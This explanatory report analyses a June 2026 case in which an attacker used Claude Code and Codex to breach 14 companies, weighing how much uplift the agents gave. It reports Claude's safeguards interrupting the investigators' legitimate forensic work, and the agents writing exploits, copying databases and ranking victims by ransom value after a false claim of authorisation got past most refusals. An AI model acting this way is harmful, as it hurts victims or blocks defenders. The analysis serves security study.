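# The June 2026 Claude and Codex Breach of 14 Companies as Evidence of AI Uplift to Novice Attackers

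## What does it mean for AI to give a novice attacker uplift?

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published by the research group OALABS in June 2026, describes how an attacker used two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and to a lesser extent OpenAI's Codex, to break into at least 14 companies. The attacker appeared to have little skill, and left behind records of more than 1,000 sessions with the agents. How much of the damage came from the AI depends on how many companies the same person would have breached with every other tool on the internet but no AI, which might be 14, two or none.

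*Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, an article on the security news site Help Net Security, treats the case as confirming a long-standing warning that AI agents could lower the skill needed for hacking. That may be right, but people with little skill also broke into computers before AI, so the breach alone doesn't show how much the agents helped. That requires comparing what the attacker did with the agents to what the same person could have done without them. This comparison is usually called uplift, and defining it properly requires a few other concepts.

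### Coding agents

A chatbot answers in text, so someone who asks it how to do a technical job still has to type the commands, read any error messages, work out what they mean or paste them into the chat, and try again.

A coding agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it run commands, write and execute code and pursue a goal over many steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a model can only respond with text unless it has tools, which let it read and edit files, run commands, search the web and connect to other services. The agent gathers information, takes an action, checks the result and uses it to choose the next action, sometimes for dozens of actions in a row. If a user asks Claude Code to fix a program that fails its tests, the agent may run the tests, read the errors, look for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. OpenAI's *Codex CLI*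 describes Codex, a similar tool, as able to read, change and run code on the user's own machine.

The same loop works for a break-in, with a failed attack in place of the failed test and an error message that helps the agent choose what to try next. This matters more to a beginner than to an expert, because lack of knowledge is the biggest obstacle when something goes wrong and has to be fixed. A beginner using a chatbot has to notice that an answer was wrong and explain how, while an agent gets the failure back directly and can try something else. Anthropic advises users to delegate to Claude Code as they would to a capable colleague, without specifying which commands to run. But users can also interrupt and redirect the agent at any point, so how much a given person contributes has to be determined case by case.

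Claude Code also saves each message, tool call and result in a plain text file on the machine where it runs. An investigator with access to these session logs can see which steps came from the person and which from the agent.

### The stages of an intrusion

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that sorts them under 15 goals. For most purposes five stages are enough.

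An attacker first finds targets, for example by researching one company or by scanning the internet for any machine that runs a certain program. The attacker then gets in through a stolen password, an email that tricks an employee, or a flaw in the software. This first access is often limited, such as an account with few permissions on a machine that holds nothing of interest, so the attacker explores the network, steals more passwords, gains higher permissions, moves to other machines and arranges a way to return later. Next, the attacker finds the valuable data and copies it out. MITRE's list of attacker goals ends with theft and damage, but a criminal still has to make money, which takes a different kind of knowledge from the earlier stages. The criminal might extort the victim, or sell the data or the access to someone else.

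An attack must succeed at every stage, and some stages are harder than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, calls a stage that poses significant hurdles for the attacker a bottleneck, and argues that tests of AI should concentrate on bottlenecks. For example, suppose a novice has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages and a 5 per cent chance of getting through a fifth. The chance of completing the whole attack is about 3 per cent. An AI that made the four easy stages certain would raise it only to 5 per cent, while an AI that raised only the chance of passing the hard stage, to 50 per cent, would raise it to about 33 per cent. An agent's share of the work is therefore not a reliable measure of how much it improves the attack's chance of success.

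Getting in is often the hard stage of an attack, and the kind of flaw the attacker uses matters a great deal. An N-day is a software vulnerability that is already public, usually along with a fix. Attackers can still use it against owners who have not installed the fix. They may find a description of the flaw online, and often an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. NIST, the American standards agency, also defines a zero-day attack by its use of a previously unknown vulnerability (glossary entry *zero day attack*). Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a fix was public, even if the maker already knew of it. Google tracked 90 of these in 2025 and tied nine to groups that were probably or certainly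 after money. State espionage groups and makers of commercial spyware used more.

Zero-days are scarce because finding one can take an expert months, as Rodriguez and colleagues note. Known flaws take less work to exploit, but they still require some skill. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that "script kiddies", an old and rude term for low-skill, opportunistic attackers, used to be unable to exploit even known flaws unless a more skilled programmer had prepared the code for them. An attacker can get stuck turning a published description of a flaw into a working exploit, or getting an exploit that works elsewhere to work on the target machine.

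Intruders and penetration testers do much of the same work. In a penetration test, an organisation allows a tester to attack its systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the tester as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might." Professional testers often work in a group called a red team. Their work is legal because they have permission, but an observer can't tell that from the commands they run. OALABS remark that in many cases a red team exercise and a ransomware incident differ only in who pays for the report. Testers also publish many of their scanners and exploits, so any measure of AI uplift has to account for the tools that attackers can already get without AI.

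### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would achieve with the best tools other than AI. As a formula:

U = Y₁ − Y₀

Here Y₁ is the outcome when a particular person has AI, Y₀ is the outcome when that person has no AI but everything else is the same, and U is the uplift. The outcome Y can be the chance of getting into a certain system within a week, the number of companies breached in a month, or the value of what the attacker steals. Y₁ and Y₀ must use the same measure and time limit.

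Most arguments about uplift are about Y₀. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run experiments on how AI affects human performance. They meant different things by "without AI". Some gave the comparison group a search engine, while others gave it different software or human experts to consult. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic completion long before they had AI assistants, so the measured effect of an assistant depends on what it is compared with. If the comparison group has no tools at all, the AI will look more useful than it is. If the comparison group has an older AI model, the experiment measures only what the newer model adds.

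Definitions of uplift also differ in the outcome they measure. Paskov and colleagues refer to performance on a task, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Better performance may not lead to more harm, since an attacker might become far better at stealing data and then find no way to use it.

Novice uplift is uplift to people who lack the skill to carry out an intrusion themselves, and expert uplift is uplift to people who have it. Which group gains more from AI depends on the outcome being measured. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into some system from 2 to 40 per cent and an expert's from 90 to 95 per cent, so the novice gains 38 percentage points and the expert gains five. But if the outcome is the number of companies breached in a month, and AI takes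 the novice from zero to one and the expert from two to 20, the expert gains far more.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by researchers at the think tank CSIS, describes an actor's resources as rungs on a ladder, including expertise, money, tools and access. AI can supply some of the missing rungs, so the same model can pose very different levels of risk depending on which ones its user already has. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) rates attackers' skill on a five-level scale, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of cyber-capable institutions. A novice at hacking may still be experienced with AI. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but perhaps a good deal for the same person six months later.

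Novice uplift gets separate attention because there are so many novices. Murray and colleagues estimate risk from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Expert uplift mostly increases the last three. Novice uplift can also increase the number of attackers by lowering the skill barrier, the least knowledge a person needs to carry out a given kind of attack.

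### Possible, faster, or more

AI may change whether a person can carry out an attack, how fast they can do it, and how many targets they can handle. Rodriguez and colleagues call the first capability uplift and group speed and scale together as throughput uplift. Murray and colleagues instead divide uplift into the chance of success, the number of attacks, and the ability to attack larger and better defended victims. Only a change in which attacks a person can carry out directly lowers the skill barrier.

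The number of victims doesn't show whether an agent lowered the skill needed for a break-in or let the attacker make more attempts. An attacker who succeeds once in every hundred attempts can expect one break-in after 100 attempts and 14 after 1,400, with no improvement in skill or method. If an agent makes attempts easy enough, scale alone will produce a long list of breached companies. Evidence of a lower skill barrier would have to come from the individual break-ins, in steps that the attacker could not have taken without the agent.

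For beginners, it is hard to separate making an attack faster from making it possible. An attack that would take a patient amateur a year of study is possible in principle, but most amateurs would give up long before the end. If AI cuts the year to an afternoon, people who would have given up will finish. The definition of Y should therefore include the time limit, because whether someone could have done Y without AI depends on how long they had to do it.

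### What can count as evidence

Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same person in the same attack, because the attacker either had the agent or did not. Four kinds of evidence bear on the unobserved value.

A single incident shows Y₁, the outcome with AI, for one person against real companies and their actual defences. If the session logs survive, they can also show in detail who did what. An incident proves that something can happen, which is very useful when people doubt it. It does not show Y₀, the outcome without AI, so analysts have to estimate that from what the attacker seemed to know and the tools available at the time. It also cannot show how common such attackers are.

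Collections of incidents can do better on that. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco Talos gathered prompt logs that many malicious users of AI had left on machines, and sorted what those users were doing. With enough cases and some way of grading skill, researchers could check whether low-skilled people now turn up in attacks that used to take experts. But the way cases are selected can bias the result. Talos depended on attackers making mistakes, and careful attackers make fewer. Anthropic cautions that its own threat report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. Even a clear trend over the years could have causes other than AI, such as better free tools.

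Experiments with people are the only one of the four that measures how people perform both with AI and without it. In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get AI, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their results estimates the average uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, RAND, 2026) gave a set of hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom had AI tools, and analysed novices separately from participants with a technical background. Such trials are less realistic because researchers cannot recruit actual criminals and must study people with other motives and less to lose. They also have to restrict the task to a few routes of attack, and, as one expert told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route does not rule it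 out on the others. Members of the control group can cheat by opening a chatbot. Results also go out of date quickly, and repeating the study with a newer model requires new participants.

Tests of models involve little or no human participation. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which requires breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. More elaborate tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network. Some researchers design tests around beginners. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight tasks that a low-skill attacker might realistically attempt, and broke each into harmless-looking steps to see whether models would help. Tests like these are easy to repeat for each new model, and they indicate how far an agent can get when its user contributes almost nothing. They provide little evidence of what the user could have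 done alone, and usually nobody is defending the practice system.

Researchers can partly fill this gap by combining two kinds of evidence. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code the challenges from RAND's trial, with instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The trial's control group had already attempted the same challenges without AI, so its results can serve as Y₀ for the agent's results, although they come from different people and from practice systems instead of companies.

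## What happened in the breach of 14 companies, and how is it known?

In early June 2026 the owner of a server discovered that an intruder was using it to attack other machines. The owner, a friend of OALABS, downloaded the intruder's working directory, cleaned the server and gave the researchers the copy.

Attackers often relay their traffic through a hijacked machine so that victims see its address instead of theirs. This attacker went further, installing complete copies of Claude Code and Codex on the server and operating them remotely. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, suggests that the attacker did this to avoid being traced. But both agents kept their session logs on the server, so the owner's download included the attacker's instructions, the agents' reasoning and commands, and the models' refusal notices. It also contained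 programs the agents had written and files documenting the breach of at least 14 companies.

flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a blog post that uses the case to argue against restrictions on newer models, dates the OALABS analysis to 16 June. June is therefore when the server's owner came forward and the analysis appeared. The break-ins themselves probably happened over the preceding months.

### The stolen Claude installations

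Timestamps in the Claude directory showed that someone had been using this copy of Claude for months before it reached the friend's server, and OALABS concluded that the attacker had copied it there instead of installing it. OALABS put the sessions in date order and found that the early ones belonged to a software developer, who had been using Claude on a server rented from the hosting company Hetzner to design websites and do other harmless work.

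On 2 February 2026 the attacker broke into the developer's server, and on 16 February they copied everything on it to a machine they controlled at Vultr, another hosting company. OALABS could date these events because the attacker used Claude during the compromise and the agent's logs recorded it. The logs also indicate that the developer and the attacker used the same installation of Claude. Kashif (2026) writes in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that the attacker put their own copy of Claude on other people's servers, but the copy was the developer's.

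Help Net Security reports that the working directory held other stolen Claude installations, packed into compressed archives, which suggests that the attacker made a habit of taking them. According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article, the attacker repeatedly copied whole installations to servers they did not fully control, along with the full session history and the tokens that keep a user logged in.

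Other criminals also steal access to AI. According to Anthropic, they can sell the access, run attacks at someone else's expense, and have their activity appear to come from the legitimate owner. An installation copied with a working login could allow all three.

The thefts also limit how precisely anyone can date the 14 breaches. Any that the attacker carried out with the developer's copy must have happened between 2 February, when the attacker got into the developer's server, and early June. But the attacker had other copies and may have had an agent before 2 February, so some of the breaches could be earlier.

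The session count has a similar problem. OALABS report collecting "more than 1,000" Claude and Codex sessions in total, and later in the same text they call these attacker sessions. But the directory also contained the developer's old sessions about websites. Unless OALABS had already removed those, the number of sessions related to hacking is somewhat lower than the total.

### The victims and what the attacker took

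The 14 companies are anonymous. Help Net Security, HEAL Security and VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* don't give the companies' industries, countries or sizes, so these accounts don't show whether the attacker got into well-defended firms or small ones that had neglected their servers. This makes it much harder to judge how difficult the break-ins were.

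HEAL Security reports that Claude collected passwords and API keys (codes that let one program log in to another) from the compromised systems, and copied entire production databases (the live ones a business runs on) to a machine the attacker controlled. It also retrieved invoices, financial records, personal data and credentials for cloud services. For each target it breached, Claude then wrote a report describing how it got in and estimating what the data was worth.

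Individuals were also victims. The developer lost a server and a Claude installation, OALABS's friend had a server hijacked, and Kashif mentions various other personal servers. HEAL Security adds that the attacker controlled government servers, which appear in a list of 14 compromised machines that the attacker planned to use together to guess a password. There were also 14 breached companies, but the two lists can't be identical if some of the machines belonged to governments.

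The most valuable thing the attacker found was a Bitcoin wallet holding close to 70 bitcoin, which Kashif values at about $4 million. It was on a server that belonged to the Lightning Network, a system for fast Bitcoin payments. The attacker had copied the wallet's database, but it was encrypted, so they could not spend the money without the password. They asked Claude to design a way to divide the password guessing among the 14 machines, but the attempt failed.

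According to Help Net Security, the logs contain no confirmation that the attacker made money from any of the victims, though there were plans to. Claude ranked the companies by how much ransom their data might bring, in a report titled "Goldmine", and the attacker eventually obtained a list of strategies that included extortion, selling the data or the access, and stealing funds directly. The dollar figures in such reports are a model's guesses at what a criminal might collect, not actual losses.

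According to HEAL Security, the attacker also used Codex to research how criminals sell access to company networks. An experienced seller would have had less reason to do this, so it is consistent with someone who had stolen a lot of data but did not yet know how to make money from it. The agents' logs show no sale or ransom demand, but that is only weak evidence that the attacker earned nothing, because either could have gone through a messaging app without being logged.

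### Who the attacker may be

The attacker used the same agent for hacking and for finding a job. They asked Claude to help edit a résumé that contained a full name, location, education history and LinkedIn profile. VPNCentral also mentions work on job applications. Later, the attacker suspected that somebody had broken into one of their own machines. While investigating with an agent's help, they confirmed their home IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Help Net Security reports that the researchers believe, based on this and other evidence, that the attacker is a young man based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. flyingpenguin adds that the hours of activity matched the working day there.

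The résumé alone would not be enough to identify the attacker. At least two people had used this copy of Claude, and the directory held copies stolen from others, so a résumé in the logs could belong to a victim. Kashif places the résumé before the hacking spree, so it is especially important to know who was typing then. The dates of the theft help, but they may not settle the question because the developer and the attacker shared the installation.

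The IP address is better evidence, because it came up while the user was trying to protect the attacker's own machines. The working hours add little, since Addis Ababa is in the same time zone as Nairobi, Moscow, Istanbul and Riyadh. Together the clues make the identification plausible, particularly if the résumé and the IP address point to the same city. But it is still the belief of one group of researchers, and no court has convicted the person, as far as the published accounts show.

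### How reliable the record is

Nearly everything public about the case comes from OALABS. The news articles retell its analysis, so they add no evidence of their own. Most reported cyberattacks involving AI also have only one independent source. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks these reports, listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. Of these, 201 had a single independent publisher and only 57 had two or more.

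Investigators of this breach had the attacker's own instructions to the agent, the commands the agent ran, and the results. The attacker presumably didn't expect a stranger to read any of this. In most break-ins, investigators have to infer the intruder's aims from traces left on the victim's machines. *AI Hacking Incidents* can grade a case "confirmed", its highest grade, when the primary investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts.

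Some parts of such a log are more reliable than others. The stored output of a command directly records what a machine returned, and a copied database is strong evidence that someone got into the system it came from. Claude's reports on each victim are weaker evidence, because a model can misread a result or exaggerate its success. The count of 14 would be doubtful if it came only from those reports. OALABS say they based it on a mixture of tools, logs and other files left by the attacks, which is more reassuring, but nobody else can repeat the count until they publish their criteria for a breach.

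The server's owner saved only one directory before cleaning the machine, so evidence elsewhere on it may be gone. More importantly, session logs record only what passes through the agent, so they might not show any commands the attacker typed in another window, any tutorial they followed or any advice they got from a more skilled friend. Help Net Security writes that almost all of the hacking went through Claude, according to the prompt history. That history is very good evidence of what the attacker asked Claude to do, but it can't show how much they did without it.

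OALABS had at most about two weeks between their friend's message and publication to get through more than 1,000 sessions, so they had Claude write a program called ASF Triage to sort and examine them. Claude's safeguards interrupted this work several times, although its purpose was to investigate a crime. A mistake in the program could have put sessions in the wrong order or missed some of the refusals. The main findings probably don't depend much on the program, since a researcher can check a date or a quoted instruction by opening the original file. Totals across the whole collection are harder to check by hand and deserve a little more caution.

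Outsiders would need the files to do that checking. OALABS probably did not publish the full session logs, although flyingpenguin says it did. The logs contain the attacker's name and credentials stolen from the victims, and OALABS writes of recovering the logs, not of releasing them.

None of the fuller accounts, by Help Net Security, HEAL Security, VPNCentral and flyingpenguin, quotes a statement about the case from Anthropic, OpenAI, a victim or the police, or mentions an arrest. Confirmation from one of the companies involved would help more than another retelling. Anthropic and OpenAI run the models on their own servers, so they may have records of the same sessions, and a victim could compare the logs with what happened on its own network.

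In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes June. None of the cyber operations in the report matches this breach. One attacker it describes got into at least 14 organisations, but was a French-speaking activist whose targets included European political parties and media. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and left out many others, so the breach's absence is only weak evidence against the OALABS account.

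OALABS says the attacker used Claude Opus 4.5, but it mentions this while counting refusals and does not say there that every session ran on that version. The attacker worked for months with several stolen installations and could have used more than one version.

Codex used the model gpt-5.2-codex. OALABS wrote in June that all the models in the case were at least one generation behind the best then available, so whatever help they gave the attacker did not depend on having the newest AI.

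## How much of the work did the attacker do, and how much did the agents do?

In the recovered sessions, the attacker mostly picked the targets and stated a goal, and Claude worked out how to reach it. Help Net Security quotes OALABS's conclusion that much of the structure and technical work came from the agent, and that the attacker seemed unable to provide it. Kashif goes further, writing that the agents did all the hacking without much input from the user. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) calls the attacks "partially automated". That description fits the evidence better, because the attacker contributed at every stage, and the contribution mattered at some of them.

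### Who did what at each stage

The table follows the five stages of an intrusion and draws mainly on the accounts by HEAL Security and VPNCentral.

| Stage | What the attacker supplied | What Claude supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Ranges of internet addresses, domain names, and searches for Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet | Scans showing which services each machine ran and which of them looked vulnerable |
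| Getting in | The goal of gaining access, some credentials, and assurances that the work was authorised | Research on public flaws, exploit code, the attack itself, and a check that it had worked |
| Exploring the network | Pressure to keep going after the first success | A search for passwords, API keys and administrators' sessions, and a map of possible routes further in |
| Taking data | A machine to copy the data to | A survey of what each database held, and copies of whole databases, invoices and financial records |
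| Making money | Questions about what the data was worth and how to profit from it | A report on each victim, a ranking of victims by value, and a list of possible schemes |

The attacker contributed most at the start, with the Shodan queries. Shodan lets a user search for every visible machine that runs a particular program, so writing a good query means guessing which programs are likely to be vulnerable. That takes a little knowledge of where to look, but the attacker may have copied the queries from a tutorial, which takes much less.

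Claude's most important contribution was to the break-in itself. All the exploits named in the published accounts used known flaws. *When the guardrails held and the attack still worked*, a blog post from the software security company Mend, lists CitrixBleed 2 and one flaw each in Ghostscript and Livewire. HEAL Security names CitrixBleed, Ghostscript, PwnKit and Dirty Pipe. PwnKit and Dirty Pipe had been public since early 2022, and they are useful only for gaining full control of a Linux machine on which the attacker already has a limited account. The others can give an attacker initial access. Claude looked up the public descriptions, wrote code to exploit the flaws and ran it against the targets, with little further guidance, according to HEAL Security. As the RAND researchers pointed out, low-skilled attackers used to depend on a better programmer for this step.

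VPNCentral lists credentials among the things the attacker provided, and an intruder with a working password may not need an exploit. If several of the 14 breaches began with a password the attacker already had, Claude did not get the attacker through the hardest stage in those cases. But Claude may have found the credentials on an earlier victim's machine. The press accounts don't say where the credentials came from or how many of the breaches depended on them.

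Once inside, Claude could do a lot without the attacker's help. HEAL Security describes one instruction in which the attacker told the agent to try three targets, approved every command in advance and asked it not to check back. Claude Code can ask its user before it runs a command, so an approval like this lets it work unsupervised for a while, and any technical judgement during that time had to come from the model.

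Claude then wrote a report on each successful break-in, covering the route in, the value of the data, and which scheme would pay best. One option was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. The attacker had told Claude that this was a real penetration test, where the report is what the client pays for, so writing one was a natural way to finish the job. The reports were useful to an attacker who couldn't interpret a stolen database, because they explained what was in it and why anyone would want it.

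The value estimates are probably the weakest part of Claude's work. The ransom a company will pay depends on things that are hard to learn from its servers, such as whether it is insured and how badly it wants to avoid publicity. The ranking might still have helped the attacker decide where to start, even if every dollar amount was wrong.

The attacker's share of the work depends on how it is measured. Claude ran nearly all of the recorded commands, while the attacker chose the targets and decided to continue after each success. Anthropic found a similar division in most of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report, with AI carrying out or coordinating the attacks and people choosing the targets and reviewing the stolen data. In this case, Claude also reviewed some of the stolen data.

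The table may also overstate or understate the attacker's share of the work. Kashif reports that, according to OALABS, the attacker may have used another AI to write some of the instructions to Claude, and HEAL Security mentions AI-written documents that described the supposed penetration test. A model may therefore have done some of the work that the table credits to the attacker. The attacker may also have done work by hand that the logs didn't record.

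### What the attacker used Codex for

Codex did much less. Apart from the research on selling access, the attacker used it to review reports and investigate suspicious activity on their own machines, according to VPNCentral. HEAL Security adds that Codex helped check unexpected incoming connections when the attacker worried that their own servers were exposed.

None of these jobs involved breaking into a company. The attacker may have planned it that way, but Codex also refused more of the direct hacking requests than Claude did, so the attacker may have just given each agent the work it would accept.

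The jobs give some idea of what the attacker didn't know. The attacker wanted help working out whether a program running on their own server belonged there. An experienced administrator might also give an agent that job to save time, so the request is only mild evidence of ignorance. The report reviews are harder to interpret. If these were Claude's reports on the victims, the attacker was having one model check another's work, which is a sensible precaution for someone who can't check it themselves.

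### The Bitcoin wallet

The attempt to steal from the Lightning Network server shows a limit of this kind of help. The attacker already had the encrypted wallet and only needed the password.

Claude's design spread the password guessing over 14 hijacked machines. The system had to give each machine different passwords to try, collect the results and keep working when a machine dropped out. A low-skilled attacker would probably have struggled to build it alone. But 14 equally fast machines can search at most 14 times faster than one, which makes little difference against a strong password.

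Suppose the password consists of n characters, each chosen at random from k possibilities, and that m machines each make r guesses per second. The average time to find it is:

T = kⁿ / (2mr)

The 2 is there because a search finds the password halfway through on average. If each machine made 1,000 guesses per second (an invented speed) and passwords used only lowercase letters and digits, so that k is 36, 14 machines would need about three years to find an eight-character password and more than 4,000 years to find a ten-character one. Each extra character multiplies the time by 36, so adding one outweighs the advantage of having 14 machines instead of one.

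People often choose predictable passwords, and a weak one might have been guessed quickly. The attempt was worth trying for the attacker, who stood to gain $4 million and was using other people's machines, so the guessing cost almost nothing. The published accounts don't explain why it failed. The password may have been strong, the system may have had a fault, or the attacker may have given up early.

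If the password was strong, an expert with the same file and the same 14 machines would also have had poor odds of guessing it, and better code for guessing passwords would not have helped. An expert might have seen this sooner and looked for another way to the money, so skill could still have made a difference.

The attacker may have had a similar problem making money from the other victims. Claude could list ways to profit from stolen data, but a sale requires a buyer who trusts the seller, and extortion requires a victim who agrees to pay. A coding agent can draft the messages, but it can't give an unknown criminal a reputation. The logs contain no confirmed profit. This is consistent with an agent completing the technical stages and the attacker then failing to make money, though the logs wouldn't include deals made elsewhere.

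### Was the attacker a novice?

Ahmed says the attacker had almost no hacking ability, and Kashif writes that the attacks required almost no previous knowledge. Uren is more cautious and calls the attacker's skill level "questionable". The evidence for these descriptions varies in quality.

Both Ahmed and Kashif point to instructions that were vague and full of typos. The typos are almost no evidence that the attacker was a novice. If OALABS are right about where the attacker lives, English is probably not the attacker's first language. Claude also understands misspelt instructions well enough that there is little reason to correct them. Vagueness is slightly better evidence, but experts also give agents vague instructions to save time.

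It would be more informative to know what the attacker did when Claude got something wrong. Cisco Talos describes two people who relied on AI to write their code, only one of whom could tell when the results made no sense. That person ran a bulk email operation and regularly noticed when its statistics looked implausible, then pushed the model to find the fault. The other was building a tool for knocking websites offline and asked questions that showed little understanding of how it worked. Someone could make the same comparison with the sessions OALABS recovered by counting how often the attacker corrected Claude or suggested a technical way forward when it was stuck. OALABS's remark that the agent supplied much of the structure suggests that this was rare, but a count would be far more convincing.

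The attacker left a résumé and a home IP address in logs on a stranger's server, but this doesn't show a lack of hacking skill, because staying hidden and breaking in are different skills. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking criminal who exposed the address of one of their own servers and several access tokens, but was clearly not a beginner. This person downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys, which provided the way into most of their confirmed breaches. The June attacker may also not have realised how much the agents were recording, which would show inexperience with agents more than with hacking.

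The range of techniques used in an attack is no longer a good guide to the attacker's skill. This attacker's sessions covered scanning, exploit writing, credential theft and password guessing on 14 machines at once, and a few years ago an investigator would probably have taken that range as the work of a competent professional. But in another analysis of malicious users, Anthropic found that the least skilled used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

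There is also evidence that the attacker was not a beginner. They rented a server at one company and ran agents on machines hijacked from other people. They knew that someone could copy a Claude installation with its login intact and use it elsewhere, and they seem to have done this repeatedly. They also knew what Shodan was for, and knew enough of the vocabulary of professional testing to describe their crimes in those terms. None of this is advanced, but much of it would be unfamiliar to someone who had never administered a server.

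Some of these skills could also have come from an agent. The attacker used Claude during the February break-in at the developer's server, so Claude may have done part of that work. But no agent could have helped the attacker get their first one. They could have stolen it without AI, which would take some skill, or bought an ordinary subscription, which would take none.

Talos grades each attacker's abilities separately, which shows differences that a single skill grade would mostly hide. One French-speaking attacker used AI to turn a publicly known flaw into a system for collecting credentials. Talos rates this person as a novice-to-intermediate software developer but an intermediate operator. They could run fast scanners and organise the stolen data, but their code contained mislabelled vulnerabilities and features that didn't work. The bulk emailer also had novice-to-intermediate development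 skills, but knew a lot about how email providers treat large senders.

Graded the same way, the June attacker could run servers at a basic level but showed no ability to write exploits, knew little about how to sell what they stole, and had very poor operational security. "Low-skilled but not a beginner" is a better description than "novice" in the everyday sense. The attacker may still be a novice in the sense that matters for uplift, which is someone who lacks the skill to carry out an intrusion themselves. A person can know how to rent a server and search Shodan and still be unable to turn the description of a flaw into a working exploit. This doesn't settle whether the attacker could have managed with other people's exploits.

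### Why the label matters for uplift

If the attacker already had some of the necessary skills, the breach is weaker evidence of what AI does for people who have none. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion has only two stages, finding a suitable target and breaking into it. The attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding a target, and a complete beginner has a 10 per cent chance. An agent doesn't help with the search, but it raises the chance of breaking in from 5 to 50 per cent for both of them. The attacker's chance of completing the intrusion then rises from 4 to 40 per cent, and the beginner's from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Both become ten times as likely to succeed, but the attacker gains 36 percentage points and the beginner gains 4.5.

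The example assumes that the agent can't help find targets. If the beginner could ask it where to look, the gap would shrink or disappear. Claude helped the June attacker decide which services were worth attacking, though it seems to have started from addresses and searches that the attacker provided. The case is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do with a list of targets, but much weaker evidence of what it would do for someone who didn't know how to make one.

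The label also affects how many people the case might apply to. Far more people have never run a server than have rented one and experimented with it. A result that holds only for the second group would still be serious, because that group is large and some of its members already want to commit crimes, but it would not mean that anyone with a Claude subscription could breach a company.

RAND's trial divided its participants into novices and people with a technical background. The June attacker probably falls somewhere between those groups, and may have become more skilled during the operation. They had an agent for months and could have learned a lot about what works by watching it carry out hundreds of attacks. The session logs are dated, so researchers could compare the attacker's instructions from February with those from May to see whether the attacker had started to contribute more.

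## Why did the safeguards stop so little?

The June attacker relied on Claude to write and run exploits, so a firm refusal at that step might have prevented many of the break-ins. But refusals were rare. OALABS counted nine policy violation notices from Claude and one from Codex in more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker falsely claimed to have permission for the work, and the models mostly accepted the claim.

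Ten notices in 1,000 sessions is about one per cent, but that figure is rough because the total may include some of the developer's sessions and one session can contain dozens of requests. The count also doesn't show which agent was stricter. Codex produced only one notice, but the attacker used it much less, and HEAL Security reports that Codex refused direct hacking requests more often than Claude did, particularly those involving live targets. A separate filter can stop a request and return a notice, but a model can also decline in an ordinary reply because its developer trained it to, so a count of notices may miss some of Codex's refusals.

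### Where the blocks occurred

Most of the blocks came late in the attacks, when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. According to Help Net Security, the agents often recognised that these requests were unlikely to be part of a legitimate test, but the attacker got past most of the blocks. Kashif reports only one request that failed for good, for data from the online accounts of a private person and their family. Claude refused it because authorised tests don't target specific people.

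Requests for advice on selling stolen data stand out because a real tester has little reason to make them. Scans, exploits and password searches look the same in a test and in a crime. The safeguards therefore reacted mostly after the attacker had broken in and copied the databases. A firmer refusal to discuss money might have protected some victims from extortion, but it would not have kept the attacker out of their networks.

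### The dual-use problem

The permission that makes a penetration test legal is usually in a contract the model doesn't have, and the target machine responds the same way with or without one. A model given only the request can't check whether the owner consented, so it has to judge whether the user is telling the truth. Help Net Security notes that thousands of security professionals truthfully describe their work every day in the same terms the attacker used, and suggests there may be no reliable way to tell them apart.

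Even a fairly accurate filter would block many honest people. Suppose 10,000 users say they are authorised testers and 100 of them are lying. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the liars and only 10 per cent of the honest users will block 90 liars and 990 honest users. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever liars are a small minority.

The dual-use problem doesn't explain everything Claude did, though. An agent sees the whole session, which can contain much more evidence than a single request. For example, Claude ranked the breached companies by ransom value when the attacker asked, but a manager at a testing firm would probably have wanted to know which client had ordered that. OALABS doubt that even people can reliably distinguish real tests from attacks. That is plausible for a scan or an exploit but much less so for a list of companies to extort, so Claude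 had good reason to refuse that request.

### Would attackers just switch models?

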